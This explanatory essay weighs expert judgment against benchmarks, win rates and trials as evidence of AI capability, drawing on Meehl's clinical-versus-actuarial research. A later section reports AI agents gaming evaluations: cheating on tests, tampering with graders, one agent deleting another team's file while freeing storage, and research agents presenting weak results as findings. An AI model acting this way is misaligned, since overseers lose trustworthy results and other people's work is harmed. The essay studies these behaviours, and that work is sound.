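# Expert Recognition and Measured Outcomes as Evidence of AI Capability

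## What counts as expert recognition and what counts as a measured outcome

People judge how capable an AI system is in two main ways. They ask skilled practitioners what they think of its work, or they record results such as games won, questions answered correctly, hours saved or patients harmed. The two methods can lead to different conclusions. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) compared how long software developers took with and without AI tools. The developers believed afterwards that the tools had cut their working time by 20%, but the recorded times were 19% longer with the tools.

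### Forms of expert recognition

Expert recognition is a judgment by skilled practitioners about whether an AI system is competent in their field. The least formal kind is an impression from casual use, as when a programmer tries a new model for an afternoon and tells colleagues that it is good at finding bugs. Nobody chose the tasks beforehand or counted the failures, and the programmer knew that a machine had done the work. Experts can still notice weaknesses this way that no test designer thought of.

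Grading is more disciplined because the expert marks one piece of work against a stated standard. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians marked AI answers to medical questions as correct or incorrect. They could abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer, and the median abstention rate rose from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest.

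To give a side-by-side preference, an expert compares two pieces of work on the same task and picks the better one. This suits work such as slide decks or legal memos, for which nobody can write an answer key. The preference doesn't show whether either piece was good enough to use.

A self-report is a practitioner's own estimate of how much an AI system helps them, such as the developers' 20%. Because it is about their work with the tool, a practitioner can judge the tool's output quite accurately and still misjudge the time it saves. Experts also forecast what a system will do in a study or what AI will be unable to do by some date. We can eventually check a forecast against what happened, if it was precise enough.

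### Forms of measured outcome

A measured outcome is a recorded result that does not depend on anyone's overall impression of the system. One example is the win rate, the share of contests a system wins. In a game, the rules determine the winner. Another example is a task metric, a score on a fixed set of tasks that are usually graded automatically. A timed trial compares how long people take with and without an AI system. The difference is one kind of uplift, which is how much better or faster people do a task with the system.

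Timed comparisons can easily mislead if people choose when to use the AI. Developers might use it only for easy jobs, which would make it look fast whatever it contributed. A randomized trial removes that choice by assigning each person or task at random to a group with or without the AI. With enough tasks, the two groups should be about equally difficult, so researchers can attribute any remaining difference in time to the AI.

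The end outcome is the result that the work exists to produce, such as a patient's health or software that stays maintainable. It can be easy to record. In a 2012 guide to agreement between raters, McHugh writes that data collectors will seldom get wrong whether a sepsis patient survived, but need training to rate the redness around a wound consistently. However, end outcomes arrive late and have many causes besides the AI, which makes task metrics appealing because they can be measured in an afternoon.

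### Blinded grading belongs to both

In blinded grading, experts judge work without being told whether a human or an AI produced it. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, a project of the AI company OpenAI, collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations and gave the same tasks to AI models. Other professionals in each occupation then read the request and ranked the unlabeled results, spending over an hour on each comparison. These rankings are expert recognition. Claude Opus 4.1, the strongest model in the comparison, had a headline win rate of 47.6% on 220 tasks, meaning that graders rated that share of its work as good as the human's or better. Because the work was unlabeled, the graders' opinions of Claude had little chance to affect this result.

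Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the filenames but left the style and content of the outputs unchanged, so graders may still have been able to tell which model they were grading. They might have recognized OpenAI's models by their em dashes or Claude by its first-person phrasing, and Grok's output occasionally contained the name Grok. This kind of blinding reduces the influence of a system's reputation but may not eliminate it.

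### How far experts agree with each other

If a panel of experts is to serve as a measuring instrument, it matters how often two of them give the same reading. Patwardhan and colleagues put the figure for their graders at 71%. A raw percentage is hard to interpret, though, because two graders who were merely guessing would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, allows for this:

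κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement, and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two physicians mark 100 answers. Both mark the same 70 correct and the same 10 incorrect, so their observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.80. They disagree on the other 20, with each physician marking ten correct that the other marks incorrect. Each has therefore marked 80 answers correct and 20 incorrect. By chance they would agree on "correct" 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the time and on "incorrect" 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the time, so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.68. Kappa is then 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38, well below the observed agreement of 0.80.

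A panel can judge one quality fairly reliably and another poorly. The ten physicians in the German study agreed on 84.1% of answers on average, with a mean kappa of 0.612, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed much less on how difficult each question was, reaching only 0.208 on a related statistic with the same scale.

Kappa can also mislead when nearly every rating falls in one class, because chance agreement is then so high that a few disagreements pull kappa towards zero. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), two physicians checked the labels that an AI model had given to health queries. They judged about 97% of the labels reasonable, yet kappa was between 0.00 and 0.18. It is safer to look at the percentage and kappa together, but neither shows that the raters are right, since experts with the same training can make the same mistake.

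### Win rates and Elo ratings

A win rate depends on the opponent: winning 90% of games against beginners is a modest achievement. The Elo system, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess, deals with this by giving every player a rating. The difference d between two ratings yields the expected score of the player it is measured from:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The expected score, E, counts a win as 1 and a draw as one half. For a player rated 200 points above the opponent, 10^(−200/400) is about 0.316, so E is 1 / 1.316, or roughly 0.76. Players gain points when they score above E and lose points when they score below it. Ratings are meaningful only within a pool of players who have faced one another, directly or through common opponents. They also have no true zero, so a rating of 2800 does not mean twice the skill of 1400.

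Evaluators can rate AI models in the same way, by treating each user's preference between two answers as a game. It is less clear what these ratings measure than it is in chess. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*, with some reservations, that being good at a game is very nearly the same as being likely to win it, so win rate is a fairly direct measure of ability at games. In other domains it is a much less direct measure. A model that outscores another on a coding test at odds of a thousand to one is not necessarily a thousand times better at coding.

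### Benchmarks and automated graders

Many measured outcomes for AI come from benchmarks. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the key. Of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed, 81.3% used exact matching at least in part and 13.0% used human ratings. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

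Exact matching works for grading a number or a multiple-choice letter, but prose needs a more elaborate automated grader (a program that scores work in place of a person). Early graders counted the words a text shared with a human-written reference, so they marked down good paraphrases. Later graders compared numerical representations of meaning, which can be almost the same for a sentence and its negation. The newest approach is to prompt an AI model to grade the text.

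*The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) found that developers usually validate these grading programs by correlating their scores with human judgments, and that the correlations vary from one dataset to another. One variant of ROUGE, a word-overlap score for summaries, performed worst of the ROUGE variants in one study and best in another. An automatic score on open-ended work is therefore often an approximation of human judgment, with some added error.

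The error can be small. In the German medical study, the best AI grader agreed with the physicians' consensus almost as well as a typical physician agreed with the other nine (a kappa of 0.694 against 0.709). But of the five AI models that graded their own answers, four scored them 8 to 16 percentage points higher than models from other families did. Most of the AI graders also almost never abstained. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) repeats the GDPval comparison with an AI judge in place of the professionals, and reports that each pair of its three candidate judges agreed 72% to 77% of the time. This is evidence that AI judges are consistent with one another, but not that professionals would have made the same choices.

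### Whether the test measures the ability

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that a construct is a quantity that, unlike height, nobody can measure directly. Researchers can only check indirectly whether a test measures mathematical reasoning, for example. Its scores should rise and fall with scores on other tests of mathematical reasoning (convergent validity) and track scores on tests of other abilities less closely (discriminant validity).

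In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied both checks to 56 benchmarks, using results from 53 models. Two benchmarks with different capability labels, such as "reasoning" and "knowledge", often ranked the models about as similarly as two with the same label. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. A developer who reports high BBQ accuracy as evidence of low bias may therefore be showing mainly that the model reasons well.

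Two tests with the same label may correlate weakly because their designers meant different things by it, so a weak correlation does not prove that either test is bad. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) describes a workshop where researchers showed how far they agreed with provocative statements about AI by where they stood in a room. They had almost no consensus on what "reasoning" means for an AI system. Test format also affects performance. Philipp and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the performance of medical models fell by 39% when the questions no longer had multiple-choice options.

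Even when a valid test's scores are only loosely linked to ability, they can be used to rank test-takers, but not to judge how large the gap between them is. Lewis points out that if one pupil scores 6 out of 10 in mathematics and another scores 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it would be absurd to call that pupil 50% better.

### Saturation and small samples

A test is saturated when systems score so high that it no longer separates them or sets an upper limit on their ability. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated only when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable. If the top models cluster without nearing that score, the paper calls this stagnation. By its index, 29 of 60 language benchmarks showed high or very high saturation.

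MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, is a familiar example of saturation. Several models have scored above 90% on it, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU score, though developers can have other reasons for leaving a test out. Saturation may mean that the models have mastered the task, or that the test was too narrow or too short to reveal the differences that remain.

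The uncertainty that comes from a short test is easy to estimate. For a score s on n questions, the standard error is about √(s(1 − s)/n). If two models score 90% and 87% on a 200-question test and their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 3.2 percentage points. By the usual 95% convention, a gap of up to about 6 points could be chance, so the 3-point lead doesn't establish which model is better. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

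### When the two kinds of evidence are put together

Expert recognition and measured outcomes can each be favorable or unfavorable to a system, which gives four cases.

| Experts | Measurements | What could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable | Favorable | The system is competent at the task, or experts and test share a blind spot |
| Unfavorable | Unfavorable | The system is not competent at the task, or everyone tried it under poor conditions |
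| Favorable | Unfavorable | The experts overestimate it; the test misses or penalizes the ability; the two answer different questions; there are too few tasks or experts |
| Unfavorable | Favorable | The experts underestimate it; the test rewards something easier than the ability; the two answer different questions; there are too few tasks or experts |

The cases of agreement are less secure than they look. An AI judge that approximates human graders may also share their preference for polished prose, and its favorable score then adds little to theirs. A shared unfavorable verdict can result from how people set up the system. In the GDPval work, researchers kept the same model, GPT-5, but prompted it to check its files carefully and changed some of the software around it. Together, these changes removed a visual fault that had affected over half of its PDFs. The prompting raised its win rate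 by 5 percentage points.

Physicians may like a system's answers even though it scores poorly on a medical benchmark. Fluent wording may have won the physicians over, or the benchmark may have an outdated answer key or a scoring program that rejects correct answers in an unexpected form. Both results could also be right if the physicians were judging whether an answer would help a colleague and the benchmark tested recall of rare facts. If only three physicians read ten answers each, the disagreement may be due to chance.

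The same four explanations are possible in the reverse case, where experts dismiss a system that scores well. They may be judging it by an older version, or by how unlike their own work its output looks. Or they may have noticed that the test questions resemble published material in the model's training data, so its score reflects memorization.

An observer can't tell from the disagreement alone which of these explanations is right. Anyone who concludes that the experts are biased because the other side has a number is assuming that the test is valid, and anyone who concludes that the test is bad because the experts know their field is assuming that they judged well on this occasion. Each explanation calls for a different check. More tasks and more graders will shrink a gap that was due to chance, and blinded grading will shrink one that was due to the system's reputation. If the test may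 be at fault, researchers can compare it with other tests of the same ability, or with end outcomes where records exist. If the experts were judging something different from what the test measured, the gap will remain after all these checks, and someone has to decide which of the two matters for the decision at hand.

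## The case for letting measured outcomes decide

When experts and measurements disagree about an AI system, one policy is to side with the measurement unless someone can show what is wrong with it. Supporters of this policy can accept that tests are imperfect. They argue that expert judgment has a long record of doing worse than simple calculation, or at best equally well, in fields where researchers could later check both against what happened. This record comes mostly from psychology and began before there were AI systems to judge.

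### Formulas against clinicians

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether specialists who weigh each case in their heads predict human behavior better than rules that turn information about the case into a prediction by fixed steps. He was interested in questions with a few possible answers, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend if released. His "actuarial" rules relied on how often each outcome had occurred in similar past cases, as an insurer's tables do.

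One study Meehl reviewed covered 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk predicted each student's first-term grades by putting two numbers, high school rank and an aptitude score, into an equation that researchers had derived from an earlier group. Counselors, most of them with doctorates, had the same two numbers plus other test scores, an eight-page form and an interview with the student. According to the extracts in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the counselors' predictions correlated with actual grades at 0.35 for men and 0.69 for women, and the clerk's at 0.45 and 0.70. The differences were not statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that the equation was better, but the counselors did no better than the clerk despite having more information.

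An even cruder method predicted parole outcomes well. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, describes how the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners 0 or 1 on each of 21 factors, such as whether they had held a job, and added up the points. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess also had predictions from two prison psychiatrists. Of the men each psychiatrist expected to fail on parole, 30% did so for one and 51% for the other. The equivalent figure for Burgess's method was 69% according to Meehl and 51% according to Recht. By either account, the method at least matched the better psychiatrist, even though the psychiatrists could set doubtful cases aside.

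Meehl counted 16 to 20 such comparisons, depending on how strictly one chose them. In all but one, the actuarial predictions were about as good as the clinicians' or better. He drew cautious conclusions because nearly all the studies dealt with predicting reoffending, recovery from psychosis or success in training, and he knew little about the clinicians' skill.

Later meta-analyses pooled the results of many more studies. *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) covered 136 and found formulas about 10% more accurate than experts on average. In Recht's summary of the paper's main count, formulas were ahead by at least about five percentage points in 46% of the comparisons, the two sides were closer than that in 48%, and experts were ahead by that margin in under 6%. Other ways of analyzing the same studies raised the experts' share to as much as 16%.

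The formula therefore typically matched the experts or modestly outperformed them. Meehl thought a tie counted against the experts nearly as much as a loss, because the formula cost so much less. In 1986 he wrote that it was not sound ethical practice to charge a patient or the taxpayer ten times as much for a less accurate forecast.

### Why simple rules do so well

Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl gave several reasons for the result in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). The simplest is that a rule always gives the same answer for the same facts, while a person's answer can shift with tiredness, a memorable recent case or the order in which the facts arrive.

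We can work out what inconsistency costs. The Brier score grades a forecast by squaring the gap between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If a share q of some group will reoffend, and a forecaster gives everyone in it the probability p, the average score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

A forecast's expected Brier score, which is its average squared error, is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records and 30 of them will reoffend. A table that gives each of them a 30% chance of reoffending scores 0.21. An expert who gives half of them 10% and the other half 50%, on a hunch unrelated to who will reoffend, gets a worse score of 0.25, even though the expert's forecasts also average 30%.

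Recht proves a general version of this. Once everyone agrees to score predictions by their average success, the best prediction for a person depends only on the scoring method and how often the outcome occurs among people with the same data. Past rates are a good estimate of that frequency as long as the future resembles the past. He concludes that statistical rules win "almost by definition", which he means partly as a criticism of the contest.

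Rules also weight evidence better than experts do, even when the experts supply that evidence. In one study that Meehl described, skilled judges read a client's first interview and rated several specific features of the case. A crude formula that combined their ratings correlated at 0.52 with the client's later progress in a new sample of 47 cases. When the same judges made their own overall predictions from the same interviews, they didn't agree with each other, and their predictions had no validity.

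*Data integration in legal evaluations* (Faust, 1989) reports that simple additive models can usually reproduce the judgments that clinicians attribute to complex interpretation. Specialists often say that they interpret each fact in light of the others instead of just adding the facts up, but the paper also reports that people have trouble detecting patterns among just two or three variables.

Practice might correct these faults if experts found out when they were wrong, but many rarely do. A parole board never learns how the men it kept in prison would have behaved outside, and a psychologist who writes a report for a court may hear nothing more about the case. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein include prompt feedback among their conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. Researchers who build a formula, by contrast, derive it from cases whose outcomes they already know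 and can then test it on new ones.

### Applying the argument to AI

These studies compared ways of predicting events, usually what a person would do. They apply to AI only if calling a system competent amounts to predicting how well it will do on future work. Much expert recognition seems to fit that description. An accountant who reads a dozen of a model's answers and decides that it could handle routine tax returns has combined a few cues in their head, as the Minnesota counselors did. Another accountant might give more weight to the one bad answer, and neither may ever learn how the returns turned out.

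Hiring is a closer parallel than parole, since employers ask roughly the same thing about a candidate that companies ask about an AI system. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled studies that compared formulas with overall judgment as ways of combining information about applicants. Predictions were worse when people used judgment, even if they knew the job and the organization well. According to the abstract, reprinted by Decision Science News, using a formula improved the prediction of job performance by more than 50%.

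But the measures of job success in this research included supervisors' ratings, so the formula was partly predicting another expert's opinion. The finding is good evidence for combining information by rule, but much weaker evidence that an employer could do without expert judgment altogether.

Another difficulty is that a benchmark score is usually more like a predictor than like one of Meehl's outcomes. In the Minnesota study, the aptitude score was a predictor that went into the equation, and the students' grades were the outcome that showed whether the prediction was right. Researchers trusted the equation because they had derived it from one group of students and tested it on another. A benchmark needs a similar record of predicting results that people care about. Without that record, preferring the benchmark to the experts means relying on one untested predictor instead of another.

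The argument is stronger when the measured outcome is the thing in dispute. In the trial by Becker and colleagues, the recorded times contradicted the developers about their speed, and nobody needed a further study to show that those times measured speed.

### Reasons to distrust experts on AI in particular

Experts may have a stake in whether AI is judged capable. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces Meehl's 1986 list of reasons why psychologists resisted his findings. The list includes fear of losing work, damage to professional self-image, and a general resentment at the idea that a computer could do things better than a human mind. Meehl admitted feeling this resentment himself about psychoanalytic inference. A translator or radiologist could easily have similar motives for underrating AI, while a consultant who sells AI projects has a motive to overrate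 it. Citing such motives makes it easy to dismiss critics without answering them. An expert's stake in the result is a good reason to ask for an independent check, but it doesn't show that the expert is wrong.

Experts may also be judging an outdated system. A lawyer who once caught a chatbot inventing court cases may still be describing that chatbot two years later. Measurements go out of date too, but a published score, unlike most impressions, normally comes with the name of the model and the version of the test, so readers can see how old it is and someone else can run the test again.

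Fluent writing can also mislead experts. When a person writes a clear, well-organized report that uses the right terms, that is some evidence that they understand the subject, because few people can write that way about something they don't know. A language model can write equally well whether or not its content is correct. An expert who has spent decades treating polish as a sign of competence may judge a model's output the same way without noticing.

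Finally, experts may change what they mean by competence after a machine has shown it. This is known as the AI effect, which the historian Pamela McCorduck described in *Machines Who Think* (1979). The computer scientist Larry Tesler described intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. Reading printed text is an example. Recht notes that in 1986 Meehl thought computers could still barely recognize characters. They now do it routinely, and few people would cite it as a sign of intelligence.

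Changing the definition is sometimes reasonable. If a program solves a task by a shortcut, we learn that the task was a poor test of the ability, which is an ordinary problem of construct validity. But an expert who revises the standard after every result can never turn out to be wrong. If the expert writes down in advance what a system would have to do to count as competent, others can see any later revision and check the expert's opinion by measurement.

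### Professor Glotz's broken leg

Meehl himself raised the best-known objection to this argument. Suppose a table gives a 90% chance that Professor Glotz will go to the movies on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will predict that he stays home, while the table will be wrong because it has no column for broken legs.

Experts sometimes know a decisive fact that the formula leaves out. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) makes a similar point about emergency rooms, where physicians draw on background knowledge and training that are hard to build into a statistical model. If the expert who split the 100 prisoners into two halves had noticed a real difference between them, so that 10% of one half and 50% of the other reoffended, the expert's Brier score would have been 0.17, better than the table's 0.21.

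With AI, a programmer might notice the decisive fact about a benchmark, such as that its questions and answers were in the model's training data.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl replied that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions to it. Suppose a formula is right in 80 cases out of 100, and an expert overrules it in ten of them. If three of those changes correct an error and seven replace a correct prediction with a wrong one, accuracy falls to 76%. Meehl had found signs of this in a study of 14 counselors predicting the grades of 543 students. Counselors who knew the formula's prediction tended to be less accurate than the formula alone, though the result was borderline significant.

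A broken leg is also an unusually easy exception to recognize, because anyone can see the cast and knows it makes a trip to the movies unlikely. A clinician who says "This patient seems different to me" is making a much weaker claim. Meehl's answer was to record how often such hunches turn out right, and to ignore them if they do worse than the table. This is why he wrote that "always the actuary will have the final word." The same policy would work for AI. If experts overrule a test because the model "doesn't really understand", someone can log each case and count how often later results support them. The objection that a benchmark is contaminated would hold up under this policy, because other people can look for the questions in the training data.

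The reply depends on experts' exceptions being mostly false alarms, and that may vary by field. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* reviewed 41 studies comparing clinicians with statistical models that forecast how patients will fare. It found that clinicians were as good as the models, and sometimes better, at telling higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. Thirty-nine of the studies had a high risk of bias, so the review is weak grounds for preferring clinicians. It is still a reason not to assume that every formula in use today has the advantage that Grove and colleagues found on average.

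### Whether the outcome is the one that matters

Recht explains that Meehl thought clinicians' expertise indispensable for open-ended questions, and claimed an advantage for formulas only where the possible outcomes were few and the data could be made machine-readable. Much of the work people now give to AI, such as planning a project or advising a client, has no short list of possible outcomes. Someone has to choose what to record, and we can't use a formula to establish that they chose well.

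An accurate prediction of the right event may not be enough to decide what to do. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) accepts that statistical predictions have consistently beaten clinical ones, but argues that this doesn't by itself show that doctors should have to follow standard guidelines. One reason for caution is that a decision also depends on how bad each kind of error would be. A hospital might reasonably prefer a less accurate system if its mistakes were mostly false alarms and the more accurate system's were mostly missed cancers.

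Someone who relies on a measurement to overrule the experts, then, has to show that it records the end outcome or reliably tracks it. The link also has to hold after people start aiming for a high score, and according to Goodhart's law it may not. Suppose a company runs a randomized trial of two AI systems for customer support and compares how many requests each one closes per hour. Even in a flawless trial, the system that gets rid of customers without solving their problems could score higher. If the support staff say that this is happening, the company would have to find out how many of the customers came back, because a larger trial with the same measure wouldn't test the staff's claim.

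## The case for letting expert judgment decide

The opposite policy is to side with skilled practitioners when a measurement contradicts them, unless someone can show that they judged badly. Supporters can accept Meehl's results, because everyone in his studies agreed beforehand on the outcome to predict, such as a student's grades. With AI, people often disagree about whether a test measures the right thing, and those who do the work may be best placed to tell.

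### Tests that nobody has validated

In 1955 Meehl himself wrote, with fellow psychologist Lee Cronbach, that any test of a quality that can't be measured directly needs construct validation. Critics now apply this standard to AI benchmarks, including in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026).

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues made this criticism in 2021, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover, a Sesame Street character, visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the world. Raji and colleagues argued that researchers were treating a few datasets as similarly complete, even though a dataset contains only what its makers chose to put in it. Researchers took ImageNet, a set of labeled photographs, as a measure of progress in vision generally, and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks, as a measure of language understanding.

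Bean and colleagues later counted how often benchmark designers justify such choices. Twenty-nine experts reviewed the 445 papers that introduced a language model benchmark, out of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. About 22% did not define the ability the benchmark was meant to measure, and 47.8% of the definitions in the others were contested, so about 59% of the benchmarks had a contested definition or none. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark was valid.

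A practitioner can sometimes find a fault in a benchmark by reading its questions. AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues note that success on these problems would not predict how well a model performs on problems with larger numbers.

Someone also has to decide which tasks a benchmark includes and how much each counts. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the "benchmark lottery", the hypothesis that small changes in the choice of tasks can change how systems rank. Suppose model A scores 80 in coding and 60 in law, while model B scores 65 and 70. If the two subjects count equally, A leads by 70 to 67.5. If law counts double, B leads by about 68 to 67. No one can tell from the scores alone which weighting is right, but a firm's lawyers and programmers may know which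 mix resembles their work.

The other side can reply that a benchmark without evidence of validity may still be valid. *The Benchmark Trap* concludes that many benchmarks are largely useless or misleading, a stronger conclusion than the counts support. Bean and colleagues themselves judge GSM8K generally valid for grade-school mathematics, even though contamination has probably raised its scores. Their experts agreed only moderately, with a statistic similar to kappa averaging 0.524 on 46 papers that two people reviewed. People also rarely validate an expert's impression of a model before relying on it.

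### When the score becomes a target

According to Goodhart's law, when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about the difficulty of using statistical regularities to steer monetary policy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it its familiar form in 1997. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) applies the law to public benchmarks, where a high score may reflect contaminated training data or methods that work only on that test.

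A model's test score can rise by more than its ability without any dishonesty. Suppose a developer tries 20 changes to a model and keeps those that raise its score on a public test. Some of those changes improve the model's work in general, while others only suit the format of the questions. Over many rounds, the gap between score and ability grows.

AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps, can also cheat by looking up the answer or tampering with the program that grades them. Researchers call this reward hacking. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, told agents that their work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. A third of them cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

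*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured how much cheating can inflate a score by running 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and auditing every attempt. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating. Counting those passes as failures lowers the success rate to 26.1%. Detailed warnings, including a threat of automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%.

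The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all of its own capability evaluations. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that a model that completes a hard task can seem to have an ability when it actually exploited the task or its environment. In the institute's cybersecurity evaluations, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

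Cheating rates vary widely between models. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. For ordinary tasks, it reports the share of runs in which agents cheat, averaged across 25 scenarios. The table combines figures from the tracker's front page with others from the same test, reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

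| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences between models' rates mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 also had a rate of 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Researchers also can't use these rates to correct a model's score on another benchmark, since an agent may cheat more or less often there. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using. A program that checked only the free space would have counted this as a success, but an engineer reading the log would not have.

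However, Gray Swan's rates are themselves measured outcomes, and the remedy may be better measurement. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in a coding benchmark so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. Efroni thinks human inspection and AI judges may both be unreliable for detecting shortcuts. NIST, the US standards institute, combined software with human review by having people confirm each successful cheat the software flagged.

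Goodhart's law applies to expert approval as well as to scores. If developers train a model to win experts' approval, it may learn to produce work that looks good to them even when it isn't. Experts who inspect a model's work closely are still harder to fool than a word-matching program.

### Knowing good work without being able to define it

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." For example, we can recognize a familiar face without being able to say how. If practitioners recognize good work in a similar way, a test designer can't learn all of their standards by asking them for a list.

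*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) describes some expert knowledge as having "low codifiability", meaning that nobody can fully express it in rules or procedures. Its example is a lawyer deciding how an established doctrine applies to facts with no direct precedent. A grading program could check whether the lawyer cited the right cases but might miss that the argument would never persuade a judge.

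In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about it fluently with those who do. People can acquire interactional expertise through long conversation without learning to do the work. The argument from tacit knowledge favors the judgment of people who do the work over that of commentators who have only learned to discuss it.

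An experiment by the sociologist Harry Collins suggests that experts shouldn't judge an AI system by interviewing it. Collins had spent years among physicists who study gravitational waves, and in 2006 he and one of them answered the same technical questions. Of nine specialists who read both sets of answers, seven couldn't tell which were the physicist's and two thought Collins's were. A language model that has learned from a field's texts might pass the same kind of test, so an expert would learn more by examining a finished piece of its work.

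A skeptic can answer that an expert's prejudice may be as hard to put into words as an expert's insight. Someone who dislikes a model's report "for reasons I can't explain" could be reacting to a real flaw or just to an unfamiliar style. One safeguard is to have experts rate particular qualities of an AI's work, such as how persuasive a legal argument is, and then combine the ratings by a fixed rule, as with the interview judges Meehl described.

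### Work that is hard to score

Automatic grading works best on tasks with a clear right answer, which may not be the tasks that matter most. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. The paper discusses this gap in relation to forecasts that AI will soon automate AI research. Most evidence for those forecasts comes from verifiable tasks, on which AI has improved rapidly. But researchers also have to choose a promising question and notice when an approach has failed, and no standard score exists for either.

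In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished research paper, and the paper's authors graded the result as they would a conference submission. For each of two papers, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 in model credit. The agent completed all of the engineering without human help, but the graders gave its two papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

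The agents proposed directions much like those of the human researchers. But they tested their ideas on small, handmade or synthetic datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. When automated reviewers criticized the work, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing their approach. They left over half of the credit unspent. A second system, using GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways on one of the questions.

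The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers from one point in time can't show that a gap is growing, and OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since. The study is still good evidence that the systems it tested could do a project's engineering without doing the research well. Practitioners in other fields have raised similar doubts. Software maintainers have said they would reject AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, and 25 Fields medalists have said that solving famous problems is only a proxy for mathematical understanding.

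The automated reviewers also complicate the case for experts, because in this case software that judged the whole paper reached the same verdict as the human graders. Over dozens of rounds, the automated reviewers never recommended accepting the agents' papers, and they raised many of the objections that the graders later made.

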